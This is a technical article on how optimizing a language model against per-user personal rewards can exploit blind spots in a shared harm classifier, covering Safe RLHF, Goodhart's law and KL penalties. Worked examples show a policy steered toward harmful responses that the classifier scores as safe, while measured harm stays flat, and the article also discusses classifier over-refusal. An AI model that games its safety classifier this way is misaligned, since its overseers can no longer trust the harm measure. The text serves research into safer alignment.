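# Overoptimization of a shared harm classifier under many personal rewards

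## One harm classifier and many personal rewards

Overoptimization of a shared harm classifier is a failure that can occur when a language model adapts to each of its users. For each user, developers train a personal reward, which scores responses by how much that user would like them, and steer the model towards responses that score well. They also train a harm classifier on labels pooled from many people and apply it unchanged to every user, so that the same limit on harm holds whatever a user's tastes are. The failure occurs when the steering leads the model to harmful responses that the classifier scores as acceptable. In general, "overoptimization" means optimizing a learned score past the point where it still tracks its target.

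The design combines two extensions of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a limit on harm and a separate reward for each user. RLHF, the standard way of fitting a language model to human preferences, learns a reward from people's choices and then optimizes the model against it.

### Learning a reward and optimizing against it

RLHF does not usually ask people to grade responses with numbers. An annotator sees a prompt $x$ with two responses and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952, turns such picks into scores. It assumes that every response has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the gap between two scores sets the odds of the choice:

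$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 point raises that chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 95%. Developers then train a neural network, the reward model, to maximize the probability of the annotators' choices by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}}))$. This formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, and a reward of zero has no meaning of its own. This doesn't matter for a reward, but it is a problem for a harm score, which needs a threshold between safe and unsafe.

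In the second step the language model counts as a policy: a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses to a prompt. The model as it stood before this step is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

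The second term is the KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as $\pi$ favours responses that the reference policy rarely gives. Its purpose is to preserve the quality of the language and to hold overoptimization of the reward in check. If $\pi$ can be any distribution at all, the problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

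The optimized policy is therefore the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by $\beta$, so a smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more influence. Suppose the reference policy gives a particular response once in a thousand times, and that response's reward is 2 points higher than that of every alternative. The optimized policy gives it about 7 times in a thousand with $\beta = 1$, and about 750 times in a thousand with $\beta = 0.25$.

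Developers can approximate this solution by training the model's weights, or by keeping the weights fixed and intervening at decoding time, while the model produces its answer. The simplest decoding-time method, best-of-N, draws N complete responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward.

### The harm classifier of Safe RLHF

When annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness together, a single reward has to represent both. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated the two, and the harm classifier in this design is derived from that paper's cost model. The paper's example is the question of how to become a serial killer. A complete, well-organized answer is more helpful and a refusal is safer, so an annotator who must pick one overall winner has no good option.

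Their annotators first marked each question-and-answer pair as safe or unsafe, counting it as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, from hate speech to financial crime. They then ranked pairs of responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Separating the two judgments made the labels somewhat more consistent. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

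The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harm classifier, written $\hat c$, learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. For a pair in which annotators judged $y_h$ more harmful than $y_l$, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat c(x,y_h) - \hat c(x,y_l)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_h\,\hat c(x,y_h)\big) \;-\; \log\sigma\big(s_l\,\hat c(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $s$ is $+1$ for a response with the label "unsafe" and $-1$ for a safe one. The first term is Bradley-Terry again, with "more harmful" in the place of "preferred", and it puts responses in order. The other two terms supply the missing line. They push the scores of unsafe responses above zero and the scores of safe responses below it. If both responses in a pair are unsafe, both scores should end up positive, with the worse response higher.

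Dai and colleagues justify the extra terms by imagining a response $y_0$ that lies on the boundary between safe and unsafe and scores zero. An unsafe response should be judged more harmful than $y_0$, which under the Bradley-Terry model happens with probability $\sigma(\hat c(x,y))$, and a safe response should be judged less harmful. The safety labels therefore act as additional comparisons against a response that nobody has to write. Training reduced harm much less when they dropped the ranking term and used the output of a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier as the harm signal.

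With zero fixed as the boundary, the obvious rule is that $\hat c(x,y) \le 0$ for every response the policy could give. Dai and colleagues write this rule down and then give it up, because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee something about all possible responses. They limit the average instead:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[\hat c(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

The margin $d$ makes the limit stricter. In the later of their three training rounds, the average score had to be $-3$ or lower. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that earlier work commonly uses the same relaxation for feasibility.

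The relaxation allows clearly unsafe responses as long as the average harm score stays within the limit. For example, nine responses that score $-1$ and one that scores $+8$ average $-0.1$, which satisfies a limit of zero, although the classifier rates the tenth response as clearly unsafe. Chittepu and colleagues mention two later methods that try to fix part of this problem. One requires the limit to hold with high confidence, and the other constrains the whole distribution of harm scores.

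To enforce the average limit, Safe RLHF subtracts a multiple of the harm score from the reward, so the policy in effect maximizes $r - \lambda \hat c$. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while average harm is over the limit and falls when it is under. Dai and colleagues compared this adjustable multiplier with seven fixed ones between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate ones did worse than the adjustable multiplier.

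A hard constraint is a limit that holds however much reward a response earns. The limit on average harm is hard for the policy as a whole, since the multiplier $\lambda$ keeps rising until average harm comes down. It is not hard for any single response, because a high enough reward can outweigh the penalty for harm. Chittepu and colleagues call $\lambda$ a "shadow price" for harmfulness. A filter that blocks every response with a score above zero would be hard for both the policy and each response.

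### Personal rewards

Everything so far assumes one reward for everybody. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, illustrate the problem with two users, one who prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another who prefers the reverse. A single reward model fitted to both users gives the two answers nearly equal scores, so neither user gets what they want.

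The remedy is a reward that depends on the user as well as the prompt and response. *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as giving each user $u$ a policy $\pi_u$ that maximizes that user's own reward. In practice, these policies may share most or all of their weights.

The obstacle is data. PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with language models and their preferences among the replies, is a standard test for this work. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, had about six dialogues per user from it, even after they removed the least active users. Nobody can train a reward model from scratch on six dialogues. Most methods therefore let users share what they have in common, and a widespread form is

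$$r_u(x,y) = w_u \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

All users share the features $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$, which are scoring functions, but each user $u$ has their own weights $w_u$. Suppose $\phi_1$ measures formality and $\phi_2$ measures conciseness, and two candidate answers score $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. A user with weights $(0.8, 0.2)$ values the answers at 2.6 and 1.2 and prefers the first. A user with weights $(0.2, 0.8)$ values them at 1.4 and 1.8 and prefers the second.

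"Formality" and "conciseness" are only illustrations, because a learned feature need not correspond to any quality that has a name. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) factors a large table of which user chose which response into a part for users and a part for responses, and many different sets of features reproduce the same table equally well.

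Once the features exist, only the few numbers in $w_u$ have to be estimated for a new user. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues estimates them from 10 to 20 comparisons, choosing each question to remove as much uncertainty as possible. It then applies the resulting reward at decoding time, without retraining. In their test with real users, people preferred the personalized answers to the default answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o 67% of the time. Very few features may be enough. Cai and colleagues saw a slight gain from using two features instead of one, and no noticeable gain from adding more.

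For the factored form, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* that pooling data to learn the shared part reduces the amount of feedback required, provided that users' weights are diverse enough to cover every direction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed an alternative in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*. In their method, users share part of an adjustment to the reward model's parameters, and rewards are not assumed to be weighted sums.

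### The combined problem

Putting the two extensions together gives one optimization problem per user:

$$\max_{\pi_u}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_u}\big[w_u\cdot\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_u \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_u}\big[\hat c(x,y)\big] \le \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is the limit on average harm ($-d$ in the notation of Safe RLHF). All users share the same features, reference policy, KL weight, harm classifier and limit, and differ only in $w_u$.

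Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, study a problem of almost exactly this form. A weight vector encodes the user's trade-off among some objectives, and other objectives enter as constraints. They examine whether training converges. The usual procedure alternates between updating the policy and the multiplier, and the two can circle around the solution without reaching it. Its guarantees typically cover the average over all training steps, whereas developers deploy the model from the last step. Li and colleagues add a predictive correction to each update and prove that the last step then converges to the solution, or close to it when the policy is a neural network.

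In the ideal case the solution has the same shape as before:

$$\pi_u(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w_u\cdot\phi(x,y) - \lambda_u\,\hat c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Users share the classifier and the limit $\tau$, but each user now has a separate multiplier, $\lambda_u$, which sets how heavily harm is penalized. If a user's tastes pull the policy towards responses with high harm scores, $\lambda_u$ has to be large to hold the average score at $\tau$. If their tastes never bring the average near $\tau$, $\lambda_u$ is zero and the classifier has no influence on that user's policy.

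This doesn't require training a separate model for each user. Chittepu and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from a small set of prompts with several sampled responses each, then use $r - \lambda \hat c$ to rank candidates in best-of-N. They use one common reward $r$, but replacing it with $r_u$ would give a personal policy with one calibration per user.

Research on personal rewards has mostly not addressed how to prevent harm. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly enforce safety constraints. One of the remedies they propose, but did not build, is to pair personal rewards with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe outputs. They tested how well a reward model predicts users' choices but did not optimize a policy.

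### Why designers share the classifier

The practical reason for sharing one harm classifier is that harm labels are scarce. Dai and colleagues began with about 200 candidate annotators and kept the 70 who reached 90% accuracy on a test, then trained them on written guidelines and checked samples of every batch. They describe the financial cost as substantial. An ordinary user supplies only a handful of comparisons, few of which are likely to involve anything dangerous, and that is too little data to train a classifier on 14 categories of harm.

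The second reason is that a user has the authority to decide how formal an answer should be, but instructions for a weapon usually put someone else at risk. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) was an early argument for personalization within limits set by governments and organizations. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues strongly against averaging people's preferences, but it lets only style, tone and emphasis follow the user and holds that safety and harm to others must stay universal. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* applies the same principle by separating defaults that users can change from a small set of hard rules that neither users nor developers can override. Treating harm as a constraint, rather than as another feature in $\phi$, prevents a user from giving it a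 weight of zero.

Some papers depart from a uniform limit. *SafeCRS* (2026), a study of conversational recommender systems, criticizes existing methods for defining safety at the level of the population, since a horror film may be fine for most viewers but wrong for someone with a particular trauma. A system can accommodate this objection fairly easily by adding restrictions for one person on top of a common limit. *Palette* (2026) is harder to accommodate because it relaxes general safety rules for authorized users, so that people in a certain profession may make requests that most people may not. The limit is no longer shared for those requests, and someone has to decide who qualifies.

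The shared classifier also averages over people who disagree about harm, and Gârbacea objects to the same kind of averaging in rewards. Annotators in Safe RLHF agreed on safety only about two thirds of the time. The pooled labels still give each contested response a single safety label, even though the annotators disagreed about it.

Every version of the combined problem places the limit on $\hat c$, the classifier's score. The designers care about $c$, the true harm of a response, which they can estimate only by asking people or a stronger model. The two are close but not identical, since the cost models in Safe RLHF put between 85% and 96% of test responses on the correct side of zero. A personal policy satisfies the limit once its average $\hat c$ is low enough, and the objective doesn't include $c$, even for responses on which the two differ.

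## How maximizing a reward exploits errors in a harm constraint

With a single user there is one personal reward $r_u$, one harm classifier $\hat c$, and the true harm $c$ that the classifier estimates. The classifier's error on a response is the true harm minus the score:

$$e(x,y) = c(x,y) - \hat c(x,y)$$

A positive error means that the response is more harmful than its score indicates. Averaging over a policy's responses gives $\mathbb{E}[c] = \mathbb{E}[\hat c] + \mathbb{E}[e]$, so a policy whose average measured harm is exactly at the limit $\tau$ has an average true harm of $\tau + \mathbb{E}[e]$.

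A blind spot is the set of responses on which the error changes the verdict from unsafe to safe:

$$\mathcal{B}(x) = \{\, y : \hat c(x,y) \le 0 < c(x,y) \,\}$$

In many cases, the classifier underestimates a response's harm without letting a harmful response through. A filter that blocks scores above zero still blocks a response with a true harm of 4 and a score of 1. A response with a true harm of −1 and a score of −5 passes the filter, but it is safe.

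### Where blind spots come from

Some blind spots in a harm classifier exist because nobody labelled similar text. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes every learned evaluator as a lossy compression of what people care about. The evaluator reduces many qualities to one number, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. Strong optimization then moves a policy toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score depends on their resemblance to other kinds of text in that data. If annotators labelled dangerous instructions only as plain prose, for instance, the data doesn't determine the score of the same instructions written as a film script.

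A classifier can also respond to wording instead of meaning. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of Safe RLHF's cost model. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The response explains that nobody can do it without a lockpick and suggests calling a locksmith. The cost model scored it 0.80, which counts as unsafe. A flat refusal to explain social engineering, the practice of tricking people into giving up information, scored 0.70. The paper attributes such scores to words like "dangerous" and "unethical".

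They found in two tests that the cost model often flags harmless text. On 1,000 examples from Safe RLHF's own test data, it flagged 422 of the 466 safe responses. On XSTest, which includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words in them, it recognized a proper answer in 18 cases, whereas human judges did so in 221. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain, because the first test implies an overall accuracy of 58%, while Dai and colleagues had reported at least 85% for the same kind of model. A difference in how the two teams turned scores into verdicts might explain part of the gap.

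There is much less evidence for the opposite error, a blind spot, in which harmful text passes because it avoids the telltale words. Pandit and colleagues state that this happens, but the cost model missed none of the 534 unsafe responses in that same test. In another test it passed 94 of 1,000 responses written by the Safe RLHF policy, and human experts judged 8 of the 94 unsafe. These counts don't show that missing keywords caused the misses. Pandit and colleagues also trained a replacement classifier that learns from safe-or-unsafe labels alone. It removed most of the false alarms and passed 786 of the same 1,000 responses, but the experts judged 72 of those unsafe, nine times as many as the cost model let through.

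The harm score of other responses depends on who will read them. *SafeCRS* gives the example of a request for a film in which a woman fights monsters or the undead. The film is for an eight-year-old girl, and the request mentions a severe phobia of firearms. *Resident Evil* fits the plot but would be a bad choice for this viewer, while *Coraline* suits both the plot and the viewer. The benchmark rates each film from 0 to 3 on five dimensions, including violence and frightening scenes, and gives each personal sensitivity its own weights on those dimensions. A film with a 3 for frightening scenes and a 1 for violence then has a risk of 0.67 out of 1 for someone who minds both equally, and 0.33 for someone who minds only violence. A specific trigger, such as the death of an animal, sets the risk to 1 regardless of the other ratings.

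Pooled labels don't record this information. Suppose a response would harm 2 in 100 readers, and 2 in 100 annotators label it harmful. The score that best fits those labels is $\ln(0.02/0.98) \approx -3.9$, which is well on the safe side. This score summarizes the pool correctly, and more labels from the same pool would confirm it. But the response is harmful to those 2 readers, so the classifier has a blind spot that affects only them.

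### Why the reward leads to blind spots

An attacker who wants to get past a classifier searches for its mistakes. A personal reward can lead a policy to the same mistakes without any such search. Set aside the reward's own errors and suppose that $r_u$ is exactly what the user likes. As before, the optimized policy $\pi_k$ is the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(k\,s)$, where $s = r_u - \lambda\hat c$ is the combined score and $k = 1/\beta$ is the strength of optimization. A small increase in $k$ raises the probability of every response whose combined score is above the policy's current average and lowers the rest:

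$$\frac{d\pi_k(y \mid x)}{dk} = \pi_k(y \mid x)\,\big(s(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[s]\big)$$

Multiplying both sides by the error and summing over all responses gives the rate at which the expected error changes:

$$\frac{d}{dk}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[e] = \text{Cov}_{\pi_k}(r_u - \lambda\hat c,\; e) = \text{Cov}_{\pi_k}(r_u, e) - \lambda\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_k}(\hat c, e)$$

$\text{Cov}(r_u, e)$ is positive when the responses this user likes best also tend to be more harmful than their scores indicate. This can happen even if the user isn't trying to get around the classifier. For example, if a user likes thorough, step-by-step answers, and the harmful responses that the classifier misses happen to be thorough and step-by-step, optimizing more strongly for that style produces more of them.

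The term with $\lambda$ comes from the penalty. Suppose each score equals the true harm plus random noise. Some responses then have low scores because they are safe, and others because the noise lowered their scores, so low scores tend to come with positive errors. $\text{Cov}(\hat c, e)$ then equals minus the variance of the noise, and the term adds $\lambda$ times that variance to the growth of the error. The penalty still reduces true harm, but by less than it reduces the scores.

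The formula holds $\lambda$ fixed. If training instead readjusts $\lambda$ to keep average measured harm at $\tau$, the rate gains another term. Because average measured harm is then constant, any increase in the expected error is an equal increase in average true harm.

An example with three possible responses to one prompt shows the effect. Response A is ordinary, with reward 1 and probability 0.949 under the reference policy. Response B is openly harmful, with reward 5 and probability 0.05. Response C is also harmful and has reward 5, but its probability is only 0.001. The classifier scores B at +4 and both A and C at −2. The score is accurate for A, but the true harm of C is +3.

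A filter at zero, or a large enough $\lambda$, removes B. Between the two that remain, the odds of C against A are

$$\frac{\pi(C)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{0.001}{0.949}\; e^{(5-1)/\beta}$$

| KL weight $\beta$ | Share of C | Average score $\hat c$ | Average true harm $c$ | KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8% | −2 | −1.96 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 5.4% | −2 | −1.73 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −2 | +1.79 | 4.7 |

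Measured harm is −2 in every row, so a developer monitoring it sees no change as the policy goes from almost never giving the harmful response to giving it three times out of four.

True harm also rises unevenly. By the covariance formula, it rises nearly 50 times faster at $\beta = 1$ than just after the filter removes B, before the reward has had any influence. This is because the covariance depends on how often the current policy gives C, which at first is almost never. A test at light optimization can therefore look reassuring but be a poor guide to the harm that further optimization causes.

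Raising $\lambda$ does not help, because the penalty multiplies the weights of A and C by the same factor, $e^{2\lambda/\beta}$, which cancels out of the odds. If the policy could also refuse, and refusals scored below −2, a high $\lambda$ would make both A and C rarer, but the policy would also refuse ordinary requests. C would still be as common as before among the remaining answers.

Pandit and colleagues replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when average harm exceeds the limit. Their method is "certifiable" in the sense that they prove the excess stays below any chosen $\epsilon$ if the penalty is at least the largest possible reward divided by $\epsilon$. However, the theorem bounds only the classifier's score, and all three policies in the table satisfy that bound.

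The same thing happens when best-of-N selects from the responses that pass a filter. C is selected whenever it is among the candidates, which happens 1% of the time with 10 candidates, about 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. In their analysis of decoding, Pandit and colleagues find that when the scores contain errors, drawing more candidates may no longer lead to the best response.

### Goodhart's law and its variants

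In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect described by the adage in language models. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used these to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model and tracked the gold model's score.

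The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the best-of-N results followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

with constants $a$ and $b$ that depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at $d = a/2b$. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 candidates and then used it to predict a run with 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

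Random noise alone would not make the gold score fall. If a proxy equals the truth plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy selects partly for noise, which Gao and colleagues call regressional Goodhart. Each extra point of proxy then yields only a fraction of a point of truth, equal to the variance of the truth divided by the total variance. If the truth has variance 3 and the noise has variance 1, the fraction is three quarters. Because the fraction is positive, the true score keeps rising with the proxy, only more slowly. Since the measured gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues concluded that the errors must break one of these assumptions or that some other mechanism was involved.

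Later theory examined which errors make maximizing a measure harmful rather than just disappointing. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) defines the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy and considers only the options that score highest on the measure. It calls Goodhart's law weak if increasing the measure further becomes useless for the goal, and strong if it becomes harmful. When the discrepancy is independent of the goal, the outcome depends on the discrepancy's tail, meaning how often very large values occur. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, the measure loses its usefulness extremely slowly. If it follows a power law, which makes extreme values much more common, the measure can become negatively correlated with the goal among the top options.

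A high average correlation may not make strong selection safe when errors are thick-tailed. For such errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a measure with a correlation of 0.9 to the goal can safely select the top 49% of options, but no smaller share. Safely selecting the top 1%, which is roughly what best-of-N does with 100 candidates, would take a correlation of 0.99995.

In a harm constraint, independence is the assumption that looks least plausible, because a user's tastes may well favour the kind of response that the classifier misjudges. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop it. They also sort the outcomes more finely:

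- Under no Goodhart effect, the measure stays informative and the goal reaches its maximum.
- Under a benign effect, the measure stops being informative among the top options, but the goal reaches its maximum anyway.
- Under a weak effect, the goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- Under a strong effect, the goal falls to its minimum.

If the goal and the discrepancy are both normally distributed, with variances $v_G$ and $v_\xi$ and covariance $q$, the expected goal grows in proportion to the threshold $m$ on the measure:

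$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M > m] \approx \frac{v_G + q}{v_G + v_\xi + 2q}\; m$$

Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that the effect is benign here even when the goal and the discrepancy depend on each other, but their result requires the goal to vary more than the discrepancy. If the goal varies less, it can fall steadily as the measure rises, even without a thick tail. For example, with $v_G = 1$, $v_\xi = 4$ and $q = -1.5$, the fraction is −0.25.

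In the other case, the discrepancy is thick-tailed and tends to be large where the goal is low. The effect is strong here, and the goal falls to zero, its minimum. Surprisingly, it falls faster when the tail is thinner. So how the discrepancy relates to the goal can matter as much as how large it gets.

These results apply directly here. The policy maximizes $r_u - \lambda\hat c$, while the developers want it to maximize $r_u - \lambda c$, and these differ by $\lambda e$. In the example with A, B and C, no quantity is large and there are effectively no tails. Safety still falls to its minimum as $\beta$ shrinks, because the only sizable error is on a response that the user likes.

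Optimizing an imperfect measure does not always reduce the true reward. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, ran 30,400 experiments in small artificial environments such as grid worlds and saw the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of them. In their geometric explanation, the achievable behaviours form a many-sided solid, and optimization moves in a straight line until it hits a face. It then has to turn and follow the face, which may lead away from the true goal. A limit on average measured harm adds another face to the solid. Once a policy reaches that face, it can gain further reward only by moving along it, which leaves measured harm unchanged even if true harm rises.

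In 2026 the covariance account became exact for any amount of optimization. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that when a policy is optimized for one score, the resulting change in any other score is a covariance under the reference policy. Taking $s$ as the first score and the classifier's error as the second gives the total hidden harm:

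$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_u}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e] = \text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(e,\; \frac{\exp(s/\beta)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\exp(s/\beta)]}\right)$$

They also compare a policy optimized for an imperfect reward with one optimized for the true reward, and find that the loss depends on the exponential of the error divided by $\beta$. For an error $e$ in a harm constraint, the corresponding factor is $\exp(\lambda e/\beta)$. With $\lambda = 1$, an error of 2 points makes a response about 7 times too likely relative to other responses at $\beta = 1$, and about 55 times too likely at $\beta = 0.5$.

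The formula uses only samples from the reference policy, so in principle developers could estimate hidden harm before they optimize anything. Monteiro Paes and colleagues typically needed fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt to estimate rewards. Hidden harm is harder to estimate. Their estimates converge more slowly when $\beta$ is small, and someone would have to determine the true harm of every sample. A response as rare as C also has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples.

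### When a KL penalty protects

The KL penalty, the usual defence against overoptimization, limits how much probability can move into a blind spot. Suppose the reference policy gives a response in the blind spot once in a thousand times. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.1 can raise this rate to at most about 4%, and one with a divergence of 1 can raise it to 22%. Even if the starting rate is one in a million, a divergence of 1 allows almost 10%. A policy reaches these limits only if its reward favours the whole blind spot and nothing else.

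They also apply to each prompt separately, whereas developers usually limit the average divergence over all prompts. A policy that matches the reference policy on 99 of 100 prompts can use all the allowed divergence on the last one.

Under some conditions, even a weak KL penalty is enough to keep errors in the reward from undermining optimization. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats a reward as true utility plus an error. If both have thin tails, the error is independent of utility and utility has no upper bound, then true utility grows without limit as the penalty's weight $\beta$ goes to zero. If the error has a thick tail, there are policies with enormous measured reward, almost no KL divergence and no more true utility than the reference policy. Such a policy behaves normally nearly all the time but very rarely gives a response with a gigantic error.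 These responses are rare enough to keep the divergence small, but their errors are large enough to make the average reward enormous.

Kwa and colleagues looked for thick tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 responses from a chat model were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with exceptionally high reward. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 and a gain of less than 0.03 points. The catastrophic case therefore looks unlikely for models of this kind, and a bounded score rules it out. But Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds in practice. In the three-response example, the penalty fails even though every score is bounded, because error and reward are correlated.

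Other penalties increase more sharply when a policy shifts toward responses that the reference policy rarely gives. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) reports experiments in five environments in which chi-squared divergence often prevented reward hacking better than KL divergence did. Raising the share of response C from 5.4% to 76% multiplies the KL divergence by 22 and the chi-squared divergence by about 200. The sharper increase is useful when the classifier's blind spots are in responses the reference policy rarely writes, but it gives little protection against a harmful response that the reference policy already gives fairly often.

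How large a divergence is safe also depends on the data behind the learned score. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the true reward that anyone can gain from $M$ comparisons within a KL budget $K$:

$$\text{gain} \sim \sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

The KL budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. Beyond that point, extra divergence brings no gain and risks overoptimization. Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on $M$ with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve fitted with an $R^2$ of 0.992, but a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, so the safest reading is that returns diminish steeply. They did not study harm labels, but if the result extends to them, 500 times as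 many labels would justify only about twice the KL budget.

No fixed limit on divergence works for every model. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their best gold score at almost the same divergence. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that a model with 2.8 billion parameters overoptimized severely at divergences where a smaller and a larger model of the same family did not immediately collapse. These runs used an objective without a KL penalty, which may explain some of the difference. The right limit also depends on the optimization method, since reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement.

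Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It changed how far the policy moved from its starting point, but not the gold score at any given divergence. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. Stopping early works only if someone knows when to stop, and measured harm doesn't reveal a blind spot in the classifier, so it can't help them decide.

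### Telling blind spots from other failures

Unsafe or unhelpful outputs can have causes other than overoptimization, and these need different remedies. The most informative comparison is between the classifier's score and a careful independent label for the same response.

In over-refusal, the classifier gives a high score to a response labeled safe, so the error is negative. This steers the policy away from good answers, as with the lockpicking question. Pandit and colleagues argue that the training method of Safe RLHF makes this inevitable, because $K$ responses have only $K$ safety labels but $K(K-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so the comparisons eventually outweigh the labels as $K$ grows. In their worked example, five responses are enough to push a safe response's score above zero because it is slightly worse than another safe one.

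This calculation counts each label once. In Dai and colleagues' loss, every comparison includes the safety labels of both responses, so the number of labels grows with the number of comparisons. With equal weights, the safe response in the example scores −0.45, which correctly classifies it as safe. The false alarms that Pandit and colleagues measured therefore need another explanation, and dependence on keywords is still plausible.

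A badly set multiplier shows up in the scores. When Pandit and colleagues trained a policy with $\lambda$ between 3 and 10, many of its responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training, still scored as unsafe. The classifier had identified the harm, but the penalty was too weak to prevent it. With $\lambda$ fixed at 30, every response scored as safe, but many safe and useful answers lost much of their reward. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help with harmful responses in the classifier's blind spots, because their harm scores are already low.

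Real systems can have both problems at once. Pandit and colleagues trained four policies, one for each pairing of the old or new classifier with the adjustable multiplier or their fixed penalty. They then had people judge the policies' responses to 200 jailbreak prompts.

| Classifier | Penalty | Responses judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed | 67.5% |
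| New | Adjustable multiplier | 71.0% |
| New | Fixed | 91.5% |

Changing the penalty alone helped, so the classifier's errors did not cause all of the original failure. Training with the new classifier also produced safer policies, although it had missed more harmful responses than the old one when both scored the same texts. This may be because a classifier that flags nearly everything gives a policy little incentive to prefer safe answers to harmful ones. The number of harmful responses a classifier misses on a fixed set of texts is therefore a poor guide to how safe a policy trained with it will be.

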